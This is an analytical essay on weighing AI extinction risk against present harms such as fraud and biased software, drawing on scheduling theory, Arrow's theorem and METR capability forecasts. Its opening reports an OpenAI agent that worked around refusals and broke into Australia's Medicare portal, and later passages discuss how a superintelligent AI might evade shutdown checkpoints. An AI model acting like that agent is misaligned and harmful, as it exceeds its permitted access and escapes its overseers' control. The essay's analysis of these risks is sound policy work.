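On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and it had been assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to the Medicare portal. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal files, and created a small test file.

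OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed an address the Australian agency keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The breach caused little present harm. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". By comparison, a 2022 breach at the insurer Medibank exposed the data of about 9.7 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

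The breach matters more as evidence about control. Maurice Chiodo of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk called it "a significant escalation in seriousness" over similar incidents (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). The agent worked around refusals, and OpenAI took almost two months to notice. But the agent was still pursuing its assigned task, and OpenAI found no sign that it had kept access to the server. The incident therefore falls well short of the scenario in the METR question, in which AI copies itself and avoids shutdown.

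Australia's response to an intrusion by an OpenAI agent could reduce both kinds of risk. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the government accepted a review's proposals to make companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour immediately. A new regulator would test models independently and could impose penalties. The government plans to put these measures in an AI bill next year, and OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome compulsory reporting of breaches by their agents. The reporting duty may still miss much present harm, since a landlord's biased screening program is not a cyber incident, and is not obviously misaligned if it does what the landlord wants. Chiodo wanted policymakers to start by enforcing existing laws, such as those against breaking into computers.

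The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks is more clearly a present harm. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked increase since September 2026, and that the attacks breached some organisations' systems and put some services out of action. The attackers exploited existing weaknesses. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports rise in AI-driven attacks*, their tools can find in minutes a flaw that might have gone unnoticed for years, and some of these tools are free to download.

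People directed these attacks, so the attacks are evidence of misuse, not of AI escaping control. But they also show how exposed many systems would be to an AI that did escape. They support the early part of Kasirzadeh's scenario, though none of them set off a chain of failures like the one it describes. Repairing old weaknesses would protect customers now and leave fewer openings for an AI that escaped control, whichever of these a government cares about more.

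### Is it enough to fix ordinary failings?

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the "argument from human frailty", whose conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. Its premise is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings, such as recklessness, ignorance, greed or poor regulation. If so, reducing those failings would reduce the risk, and people have good reasons to reduce them anyway.

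The British figures give the argument some support. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. In ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, NCSC head Richard Horne blames vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long" and organisations that did "tech on the cheap". The Medicare breach also involved ordinary failings: an outdated portal, a late warning from OpenAI and officials who were slow to pass it on.

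But a defence that works well enough against ordinary crime may not be enough to prevent extinction. If a country closed those four routes completely, it would prevent a great deal of fraud and disruption. A capable AI could still use another route, and a single success might be enough. Swoboda and colleagues make the related point that humanity may get only one chance to deal with a superintelligent system.

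The argument also depends on what counts as a failing. OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend. If the company knew how to make an agent reliably accept a refusal but neglected to do so, more care would have been enough. If nobody knows how to do this, the failing is a lack of knowledge, which Swoboda and colleagues include among human frailties. The remedy is then research on controlling advanced AI, which is much of what the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

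Swoboda and colleagues add that if every technological accident counts as human frailty, the first premise is true but uninformative, because people would still have to study how extinction might happen to work out which failings could lead to it. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their limitations well enough to manage the risk.

This is still a good argument for repairing computer systems and strengthening regulators. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible or very distant can also reasonably refuse to fund research on AI takeover, but that judgement about probability doesn't follow from the fact that people make mistakes.

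### How rarely the two fields meet

Shared measures are harder to find if the people who study extinction risk and present harm ignore each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety research. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field's positions, and on how far it combined the concerns of both. The researchers counted scores of 3 and 4 as high and excluded 19 papers whose full text they could not obtain.

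| Type of paper | Engages with the other field | Combines both fields' concerns | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | Little | Little | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Coexisting | Little | Much | 72 |
| Bridging | Much | Much | 59 |
| Confrontational | Much | Little | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring also counts papers on subjects that gave no reason to mention the other field, so the 95.4% figure does not measure hostility. Open confrontation was rare, though more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%).

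The smaller counts are approximate. The two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, and their scores agreed only moderately with the model's until they read its explanations and revised some of their own. They checked only 100 of the disengaged papers, so they may have missed some that bridge the fields.

They also found that the fields share many problems. Researchers in both want to understand how AI systems reach their outputs. In ethics, the aim is often to let people challenge a decision, and in safety it is to monitor and control the system. Both groups worry about misleading benchmarks, secrecy about training data, weak regulation and malicious use, and both look for ways to make AI follow human values. Among the 163 papers that were not disengaged, about three-quarters from each field discussed what evidence a claim of safety requires. Better tests are therefore a promising measure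 for both fields.

Technical safeguards are more difficult because one can undermine another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language made a model biased against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that training a system both to protect privacy and to resist attack is harder than training it to do either alone. About a fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with resistance to attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers did, so the researchers best placed to notice such conflicts are not studying it.

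Co-authorship shows a similar separation. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and classified 83.1% of collaborations as within one field. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected within five co-authorship steps. The figure would be 21.5% if the field labels in the same network were assigned at random.

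Roytburg and Miller warn that the links between the fields depend on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths from one field to the other. But that share is still 52.9% after shuffling the field labels, so most of the dependence comes from the network's overall structure.

The 83.1% may also exaggerate the divide. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both fields. The published percentages for safety and ethics fit a calculation with only two groups, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller either left these mixed authors out or assigned each of them to one side. Either choice would hide some of the people who connect the fields. Co-authorship also doesn't measure who reads whose work.

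### Releasing or restricting model weights

More cooperation would not remove every conflict. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify the model, and nobody can recall it. Restricting the weights of a dangerous model helps reduce extinction risk because the developer can still withdraw the model or add safeguards. But it also prevents outside researchers from examining the model's inner workings or testing ways to control it, which could reduce the same risk.

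Open weights can reduce present harm by letting independent researchers look for bias and letting small organisations run models without depending on a large company. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that ethics papers often discuss openness in terms of power and access, while safety papers concentrate on misuse. But open weights also cause present harm. The attackers in the British warning used cheap open models, and ITPro reports that Russian hackers have retrained such models for their own purposes.

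The conflict therefore exists within each side as well as between them, and the best policy depends on the model. Restricting a weak model that many others already match prevents little misuse and keeps out useful scrutiny. If a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, a mistaken release could be irreversible, while a mistaken restriction can be lifted later. Australia's plan to require evaluations of open models could help distinguish these cases, provided the tests come before release.

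### Rules for the largest models, and pauses

A rule that applies only to the largest models lets a regulator concentrate on a few companies and spares small developers the cost of compliance. It can reduce extinction risk if the most dangerous abilities appear in those models first. However, it would miss any smaller, specialised system that could also cause a catastrophe, which was part of Governor Newsom's objection to California's SB 1047. The rule can also reduce present harm when many products are built on one large model, because a fault that the developer fixes in the model no longer reaches the products' users. It does not cover the simple programs that some police forces, landlords and employers use.

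This conflict is mostly avoidable, because a legislature can pass one rule based on a model's capabilities and another based on its use. A small program that decides who gets housing would fall under the second rule, even if it took little computing power to build. The two sides still compete if lawmakers will pass only one of the rules, or if a single regulator has to enforce both with the same staff.

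A pause in development, such as the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter, would give the extinction-risk side time for safety research and regulation. It could backfire if only the more careful companies stopped and the others caught up. For the present-harm side, a pause could delay new methods of fraud and give workers more time to adapt. But halting training would leave existing systems in use, so it would not help people rejected by biased software. It would also delay any medical or other benefits that new models might bring.

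Whom a pause helps depends on what it halts. A halt to public releases would keep new products away from consumers, but it would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because the agent involved was internal. A halt to training more powerful models would do more to reduce the risk of future loss of control and less to reduce current harms. Both sides might support a pause that combined a halt to training with repairs to systems already in use, though companies would have to pay for both.

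### A fixed staff of testers

Testers' time is harder to share. Suppose an institute has ten testers. If they all study whether models can escape human control, the extinction-risk side gets earlier warning of dangerous abilities, but the present-harm side loses the chance to find out whether a hiring program rejects disabled applicants. If they all study hiring programs instead, the applicants benefit, but a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until someone uses it.

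Tests of present harm may also take longer, because they often have to involve the people a system affects. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and found that time, funding and access to participants were the main obstacles to research with human subjects. Most of the sample came through a single conference, so the results may not hold for government testers. Still, an institute that rewards staff for the number of tests they complete will tend to neglect slow studies, even if its managers consider present harm more important.

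Some tests can help with both kinds of risk. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, the evaluation expert Rebecca Johnson recommends examining how an agent carries out a task as well as whether it succeeds. If the agent handles benefit claims, evaluators could use the same records of its work to check whether it broke into a database and whether it treated similar applicants differently. For tests that address only one kind of risk, an institute has to compare what another week of each would achieve. After the Medicare breach, there were calls to give Australia's AI Safety Institute more staff and money, which would let it do more of both kinds of testing, though it would still have to choose how to divide its resources between them.

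## Which questions have to be settled first in time

An institute that has divided its testers' time between extinction risk and present harm still has to decide what they should do first. In at least one simple case there is a provably best order, and it can put the more important problem second.

### A case with a provably best order

Suppose a team has two jobs and can do only one at a time. Repairing a set of biased hiring programs takes 2 months, and until the team finishes, the programs cause 10 units of harm a month. Building a safeguard against extinction takes 12 months, and each month without it adds 30 units of expected harm.

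| Order | Harm from biased programs | Harm from the missing safeguard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harm first | 10 × 2 = 20 | 30 × 14 = 420 | 440 |
| Extinction risk first | 10 × 14 = 140 | 30 × 12 = 360 | 500 |

The team should do the repairs first, even though each month without the safeguard causes three times as much harm as each month without the repairs. Starting with the repairs delays the safeguard by only 2 months, which adds 60 units of harm, while starting with the safeguard delays the repairs by 12 months, which adds 120.

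The general rule is to divide each job's harm per month by the months it needs and start with the highest result. Here the repairs score 10 ÷ 2 = 5 and the safeguard scores 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5. In *Schwiegelshohn's Proof of the Kawaguchi-Kyan Bound*, Skutella credits this rule to W. E. Smith, who published it in 1956.

*Reductions among Scheduling Problems; Single Machine Environments* (2009) gives a short proof. Suppose an order breaks the rule. Then some job with harm w₁ and length p₁ comes just before one with harm w₂ and length p₂, although w₁/p₁ is less than w₂/p₂. Swapping them delays the first job by p₂ months, which adds w₁p₂ to the total harm, and brings the second forward by p₁ months, which removes w₂p₁. The swap removes more harm than it adds, and no other job finishes at a different time. An order that breaks the rule therefore can't be the best one.

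The rule assumes one team, a steady rate of harm, and no benefit from a job until it is finished. With two teams, both jobs could start at once, the total would fall to 380, and nobody would need to choose an order.

It also assumes that there are no deadlines. Suppose the world suffers an irreversible loss if the safeguard isn't ready by month 12. If the team repairs the hiring programs first, it won't finish the safeguard until month 14. Building the safeguard first adds 60 units of loss from waiting, so it is the better order if the irreversible loss is greater than 60. If the deadline has only a 10% chance of being real, the irreversible loss has to be greater than 600. Someone who thinks that loss would be everyone's death can therefore put the safeguard first without believing that the deadline is likely to be real.

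The date matters as well. If the deadline is month 14 or later, there is time for both jobs, and present harm should come first again. If it is month 10, the team will miss it in either order, so rushing to build the safeguard achieves nothing. *Due Dates* describes a related procedure from Smith's paper, which gives all jobs equal weight. Of the jobs that could go last without being late, the procedure puts the longest one last, then repeats this for the rest. It gives the right order here for deadlines at months 12 and 14.

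### Questions that depend on each other

Some questions have to come first because others can't be answered without them. Consider four questions that a government might ask about AI:

- A: How can testers measure whether a model is able to copy itself and avoid shutdown?
- B: At what level of this ability should the government forbid a model's release?
- C: What counts as discrimination by a hiring program?
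- D: Does a particular hiring program discriminate?

Suppose questions A and B are about extinction risk, and C and D are about present harm. If A has to be settled before B, and C before D, six of the 24 possible orders are correct: ABCD, ACBD, ACDB, CABD, CADB and CDAB. In the first, the extinction risk questions come before the present harm questions. In the last, they come after, and in the other four the two kinds are mixed. The dependencies give no reason to prefer any of the six.

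Estimates of harm and time can narrow the choice, but only if the rule scores each linked pair of questions together. Measuring an ability prevents no harm by itself, so A alone would score zero and go last, even though B can't start without it. Suppose A takes 4 months, B takes 2, and C and D take 1 each. The harm is 18 units a month until B is answered, and another 5 a month until D is answered. The first pair scores 18 ÷ 6 = 3 and the second 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5, so ABCD is the best order, with total harm of 148 units against 154 for CDAB. If the harm from discrimination is 7 units a month instead of 5, CDAB becomes the best order. The choice among the six orders therefore depends on the same judgments about harm that the two sides disagree about.

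People also dispute which questions depend on which others. A numerical limit on a model's ability clearly depends on reliable measurement. METR expresses this ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the set of tasks it was using in May 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. With an interval that wide, no regulator could have enforced a limit of 40 hours.

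But some limits don't need a number. Richards and colleagues think everyone can probably agree to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons, a rule that doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, goes much further. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano wants a pause in AI development until security and the alignment of AI with human intentions are in a much better state. This would put the limit first and leave developers to show later that it is no longer needed. By contrast, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls for a law requiring companies to track and report signs that AI is speeding up its own development, which puts measurement first.

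The dependency between C and D is also weaker than it looks. Before anyone has agreed on a full definition of discrimination, a tester can send a hiring program the same CV under two names and find that it scores the two copies differently. The result may help people write the definition.

### When early work pays

People may also need to find out whether extinction risk is real before they work on reducing it. Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* examines when such work is most valuable. One reason to delay is that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, a problem Ord calls *nearsightedness*. Someone could spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another risk was greater, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway.

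Ord gives four reasons to act early. *Course setting* means finding out whether a movement is working on the wrong thing, and a correction helps more the sooner it comes. *Self-improvement* means gaining lasting skills or influence, which people can use for longer if they gain them early. *Growth* means using work or money now to have more of it later. For example, an hour spent persuading others to join a cause might eventually produce a hundred hours of work. *Serial depth* means that some research has stages that people must complete in order, like the floors of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure of this reason, because the business examples he knew of needed a lead time of a couple of years at most.

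Ord concluded that people worried about existential risk should focus on course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade, and leave most research on specific risks until later. Specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, attracts other academics, or keeps a movement going. So in his view, some research on reducing a risk may have to come before anyone can say how serious the risk is.

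Ord's advice depended on when human-level AI would arrive. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median forecast gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The leading researchers among them said 2050. If a movement grows by 20% a year, one hour of recruiting can become a hundred hours of work in about 25 years, but only 1.7 hours in three years. By the essay's reasoning, someone who now expects a catastrophe within a few years should therefore do nearly the opposite of what it advised and work on the danger directly. The danger should also be easier to see now than it was in 2014, although experts still disagree about what it would look like.

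Nearsightedness is hardly a reason to delay work on present harm, because the people being harmed can describe the harm. In 2014, someone could consistently have thought extinction risk was the larger problem, spent money on building a movement against it, and still wanted direct work on biased software to start immediately.

### Waiting before a step that nobody can undo

Waiting is most valuable when it brings information before an irreversible decision. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The model has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case publishing is worth 100 units now or 90 in a year, and a 10% chance of being dangerous. A year of tests would show whether it is safe.

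| If the model is dangerous | Publish now | Test first, publish only if safe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall it, and the loss is 500 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 | 0.9 × 90 = 81 |
| The developer can withdraw it after a loss of 20 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88 | 0.9 × 90 = 81 |

The developer should publish now if the release is reversible. If it is irreversible, the developer should wait as long as the tests would catch a dangerous model more than 18% of the time. If the tests would catch nothing, the developer loses a year's benefit and then takes the same risk.

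Both sides can argue for waiting. A sceptic might want better evidence before a government pays for extinction research, while someone worried about extinction might want better evidence before a company builds a more powerful model. The second request has more support, because money wasted on research is a limited loss, while the model's effects may be impossible to undo. Postponing safety research could also have irreversible effects if the research takes years and the danger is close.

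Many present harms can't be undone either. Nobody can give back the months that a wrongly identified man spent in custody. But the police can still protect the next person by no longer using the program that misidentified him. Extinction would take away everyone's chance to do better afterwards, so the case for addressing it early is stronger than its size alone would make it.

### Can people intervene later?

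Some critics of extinction warnings, including Richards and colleagues, expect to know well in advance when the risk is becoming credible. They argue that AI would need people until it ran the whole economy, so each step in that direction is a checkpoint at which people can intervene. They note that robotics is developing far more slowly than software and that data centres do not build themselves. Governments would also have to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction, which people can refuse to allow. Richards and colleagues compare the risk to that of an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but is so unlikely that governments spend relatively little on it.

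Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument with five checkpoints. People can decide whether to:

- build a superintelligent AI at all
- give it control over the resources it needs
- automate the whole economy
- give it access to weapons of mass destruction
- shut it down if it becomes a threat

Only the first of these comes before superintelligence exists. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the other four would work against a system much better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, break into weapons systems and leave copies of itself in many places. It could also become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would disrupt society.

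They find the first checkpoint more promising. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent and all-powerful computer was "don't build one". For this to work, developers would have to recognise that they were about to build such a system, and all of them would have to stop. Swoboda and colleagues point out that models have gained abilities nobody predicted, and that tools for interpreting a model's inner workings can produce plausible but wrong explanations. They also note that no leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023.

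Several checkpoints are reassuring only if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the five has a 50% chance of stopping the danger. If they fail independently, all five fail about 3% of the time. If a system clever enough to get past one of the last four would also get past the other three, all five fail 25% of the time.

The reply by Swoboda and colleagues is strong against a system that outwits everyone, but it assumes that this is the first dangerous system people will meet. A weaker one might do enough damage to alarm people while they could still stop it. Some evidence suggests that such incidents change what companies do. OpenAI reports that its researchers' documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and that growth picked up after the Hugging Face incident in July. But such incidents are of little use as warnings if people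 discover them too late, and OpenAI took almost two months to notice that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal.

A warning that everyone notices can also come too late. In the example with two jobs, 12 months' notice is just enough if the team drops everything else, and six months' notice is not. The checkpoints argument therefore works only if the warning leaves enough time to reach agreement and then do the work. Richards and colleagues expect full automation to take long enough for this. But a superintelligence that could persuade people to build and run things for it would not have to wait for robots. Richards and colleagues also consider this possibility, and recommend first addressing the manipulation and fraud that AI already makes possible, which would help present victims too.

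### How soon the deadline might come

How much notice people get depends partly on how fast AI is improving. The most influential recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks. They estimated, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's own research. They also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders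 cannot check the reasoning.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found rapid progress in METR's tests of public models, with time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. They had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Another year at this rate would multiply them by ten, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

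Some forecasters have moved their dates earlier as a result. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected AI that could take over AI research in about 2030, but Mowshowitz quotes him as now expecting it in 2027. Paul Christiano sees a reasonable chance that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people within six months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The magazine calls such dates outliers and reports that most people in AI safety still think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

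There are good reasons not to read METR's trend as a countdown. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear measures of success, so a time horizon of 27 hours does not mean that a model can do everything a person does in 27 hours. Progress on work that requires judgement is less impressive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

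OpenAI's internal figures suggest a large gap between AI performance on tests and on real work. In October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so they had about even odds on tasks of a few hours, not 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's trend greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. But the success rate on those tasks had doubled from 23% in March, so the agents are improving quickly, even if they started further back than the tests implied. This evidence makes a 2027 deadline look less likely, but still too likely for anyone who takes extinction seriously to ignore.

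Faster progress could also shorten the safety work. If AI cut the time needed to build the safeguard from 12 months to 6, the safeguard would score 5, the same as the repairs, and the team could finish both jobs by month 8 in either order. But if the same progress also moved the deadline from month 12 to month 6, the safeguard would have to come first again. The outcome depends on whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems. METR's results are discouraging because designing good tests of AI is part of safety research, and the models were bad at it. If the safeguard can't be ready in time, working on it first isn't enough, and the remaining option is to postpone the deadline, which is the purpose of the pause Christiano wants.

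If the dangerous systems are instead decades away, present harm comes first in the two-job example, and Ord's original advice about extinction risk applies again. People would also have more checkpoints for noticing trouble and more time to respond. Long timelines would remove the need to put off a two-month repair, but they would not justify doing nothing about extinction, since safety research might itself take decades.

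Nobody knows which of these situations we are in. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. Always putting extinction risk first fails the second test. Research on controlling AI has no obvious end date, so a team that waited to finish it before repairing the hiring programs might never repair them. The team would do better to divide the research into pieces with their own deadlines and end dates, and to repair the programs when delaying the next piece would do little damage.

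## Whether one correct ranking of AI risks exists

A government might be unable to put AI risks in one correct order even if it knew when each danger would arrive, how likely it was and what every programme would achieve. People judge risks by several criteria, and these can produce different rankings.

### Three criteria that form a circle

A hypothetical official has to rank three AI risks. *Extinction* would follow a loss of control that builds up over decades. *Misuse* would be terrorists releasing an AI-designed pathogen that kills millions of people within weeks. *Present harm* is the fraud and discrimination already going on, which add up month by month. She judges the risks by severity, certainty (how sure she is that the harm will happen) and speed of onset. She thinks AI is more likely to escape control than any terrorist group is to succeed.

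| Criterion | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Extinction | Misuse | Present harm |
| Certainty | Present harm | Extinction | Misuse |
| Speed of onset | Misuse | Present harm | Extinction |

A natural way to combine the criteria is to compare the risks in pairs and favour whichever is ahead on more criteria. Extinction is ahead of misuse on severity and certainty, misuse is ahead of present harm on severity and speed, and present harm is ahead of extinction on certainty and speed. These comparisons form a circle, so no risk ranks first.

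A knockout contest would produce a winner, but the official couldn't trust the result because it would depend on which two risks she compared first. If she starts with extinction against misuse, extinction wins and then loses to present harm. If she starts with misuse against present harm, misuse wins and then loses to extinction. If she starts with present harm against extinction, present harm wins and then loses to misuse.

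The circle would disappear if the official thought misuse more certain than extinction. Misuse would then beat both other risks, and ranking by a majority of criteria would put misuse first, present harm second and extinction third. Majority rule can therefore produce a consistent ranking, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### Arrow's theorem applied to criteria

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble extends beyond majority rule. His theorem is about voters who rank options, such as building a school or a hospital. *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha, 2011) applied it to scientists choosing between theories, treating each criterion, such as accuracy, simplicity or scope, as a voter. The same reasoning works for ranking risks.

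The official wants a rule that takes the ranking on each criterion and turns them all into one overall ranking, with ties allowed. Arrow's conditions for a reasonable rule are:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule produces an overall ranking however the risks happen to rank on each criterion.
- *Weak Pareto*: a risk that ranks above another on every criterion also ranks above it overall.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of two risks depends only on how those two rank on each criterion.
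- *Non-dictatorship*: no single criterion always settles the overall order whenever it separates two risks.

With three or more risks, no rule can meet all four conditions. Majority rule fails because it can produce a cycle, which isn't a ranking.

Another common method, awarding points for each place, breaks the independence condition. With two points for the highest place and one for the middle, the official's three risks tie at three points each. Suppose she adds a fourth risk, permanent dictatorship, which comes just below extinction on severity and last on the other two criteria. Points now run from three to zero, so extinction gets six, and misuse and present harm get five each. Extinction now leads, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

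The official could instead give up non-dictatorship by letting severity decide every comparison and using the other criteria only to break ties. This rule meets the other three conditions. Okasha discusses a similar rule for science, always choosing the theory that fits the data better, and objects that real data contain noise, so the theory with the closest fit may be fitting the noise. Severity estimates are also rough. That hardly matters when comparing extinction with fraud, but when comparing two kinds of fraud, the rule would let a tiny, doubtful difference in severity outweigh a large difference in certainty.

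Unrestricted domain is the easiest condition to question. Extinction kills everyone, so it always ranks first on severity, and a rule need not cover cases where it ranks last. A rule could then always put extinction first and order everything else by certainty. This would satisfy the remaining conditions, because no single criterion settles every comparison. But severity would still settle every comparison that involves extinction, and those are the ones people argue about, so relaxing the condition makes a rule possible without making it fair to both sides. Philosophers also dispute whether criteria are enough like voters for the theorem to matter, and Okasha has defended the comparison against Michael Morreau and Jacob Stegenga.

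The theorem does not apply to a choice between only two risks, because majority rule then meets all the conditions. The dispute between the extinction-risk side and the present-harm side often takes this form, and on the official's criteria present harm would win by two to one. But the survey by Saeri and colleagues covered 24 risks, so a government can't usually compare only two. The result also depends on how people count criteria. If the official splits severity into the number of deaths and the permanence of the damage, extinction is ahead on both, and the vote is tied two to two.

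### What comparable scores would require

The economist Amartya Sen thought that Arrow's rules used too little information. A ranking shows that extinction is more severe than misuse, but not by how much, or whether that gap matters more than a gap in certainty. Sen proposed using scores that are comparable across voters, or in this case across criteria. The invented scores below agree with the official's three rankings.

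| | Severity | Certainty | Speed | Total | Total with severity doubled | Total with certainty doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 24 | 17 |
| Misuse | 6 | 2 | 9 | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| Present harm | 2 | 9 | 5 | 16 | 18 | 25 |

Each set of totals now gives a complete ranking with no circle, but the order depends on the weights. Misuse comes first when the weights are equal, extinction when severity is doubled, and present harm when certainty is doubled. Okasha reaches a similar conclusion about science. Comparable scores solve Arrow's problem, that no rule is acceptable, but replace it with one that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn had described. Many rules are then acceptable, and nothing singles out the right one.

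Scoring the risks is not enough to rank them. If the official marks severity out of 100 instead of 10, she has learned nothing about the risks, but extinction now has the highest simple total, with 104 points to 71 for misuse and 34 for present harm. To keep the choice of scale from changing the ranking, she has to decide how many points of certainty make up for one point of severity, and no fact about AI determines that.

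Multiplying the scores avoids the problem with units. Expected value does this by multiplying severity by probability. Counting deaths in thousands divides every product by the same number, so the order stays the same. Okasha reports that rules based on scores like these can meet Arrow's conditions if every criterion has a natural zero and no score is negative. But it must then make sense to call one outcome ten times as bad as another, and the severity levels researchers have used for AI incidents do not support such comparisons.

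Multiplication doesn't give a unique rule either. Suppose one risk has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people and another is certain to kill 20. Expected deaths are 10 and 20, so the certain deaths come first. Someone who thinks large disasters are disproportionately bad might multiply the probability by the square of the number of deaths. That gives 10,000 and 400, so the larger disaster comes first. Neither ranking depends on the units.

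Grades may be easier to agree on than numbers. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes grades as a way around Arrow's theorem, and Boyer-Kassem (2026) also explores them in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*. The official could grade each risk "extreme", "high" or "low" on every criterion. But she would still be assuming that extreme severity counts for as much as extreme certainty, so she would still be making the difficult comparison, only less visibly.

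### When neither option is better and they are not equal

Weighing severity against certainty, or survival against liberty, seems to assume that there is a correct rate of exchange between them. A well-known argument casts doubt on this. Suppose that one programme would free 10,000 people whom the police have wrongly detained, and another, at the same cost, would reduce the risk of extinction by a small, known amount. An official who knows all the facts judges that neither programme is better. A change to the detention programme then allows it to free 10,100 people. This improves it, but she still doesn't think it is better than the safety programme. If the original programmes had been exactly equal, the improvement should have made the detention programme the better one, so they were not equal, even though neither was better.

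The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the *small-improvement argument* in *Hard Choices*. It relies on more than the lack of a common unit, since things can be compared without one. Chang points out that a lifetime achievement contributes more to someone's well-being than a slice of apple pie, though no unit measures both. Similarly, extinction is clearly worse than one wrongly rejected job application, even if neither has a price. Comparison becomes difficult when the options are closer.

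An obvious reply is that one programme is better, or that they are exactly equal, and the official just can't tell. She could know every fact about AI and still not know how much liberty matters compared with survival. Chang answers with choices where a person can hardly be mistaken. Someone can taste lemon sorbet and apple pie, find neither tastier, add whipped cream to the pie, and still find neither tastier. A patient might judge a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches in the same way. For other choices, Chang argues that people need only enough confidence to act on, not knowledge, and that they can sometimes be this confident that neither option is better and that the two aren't equal.

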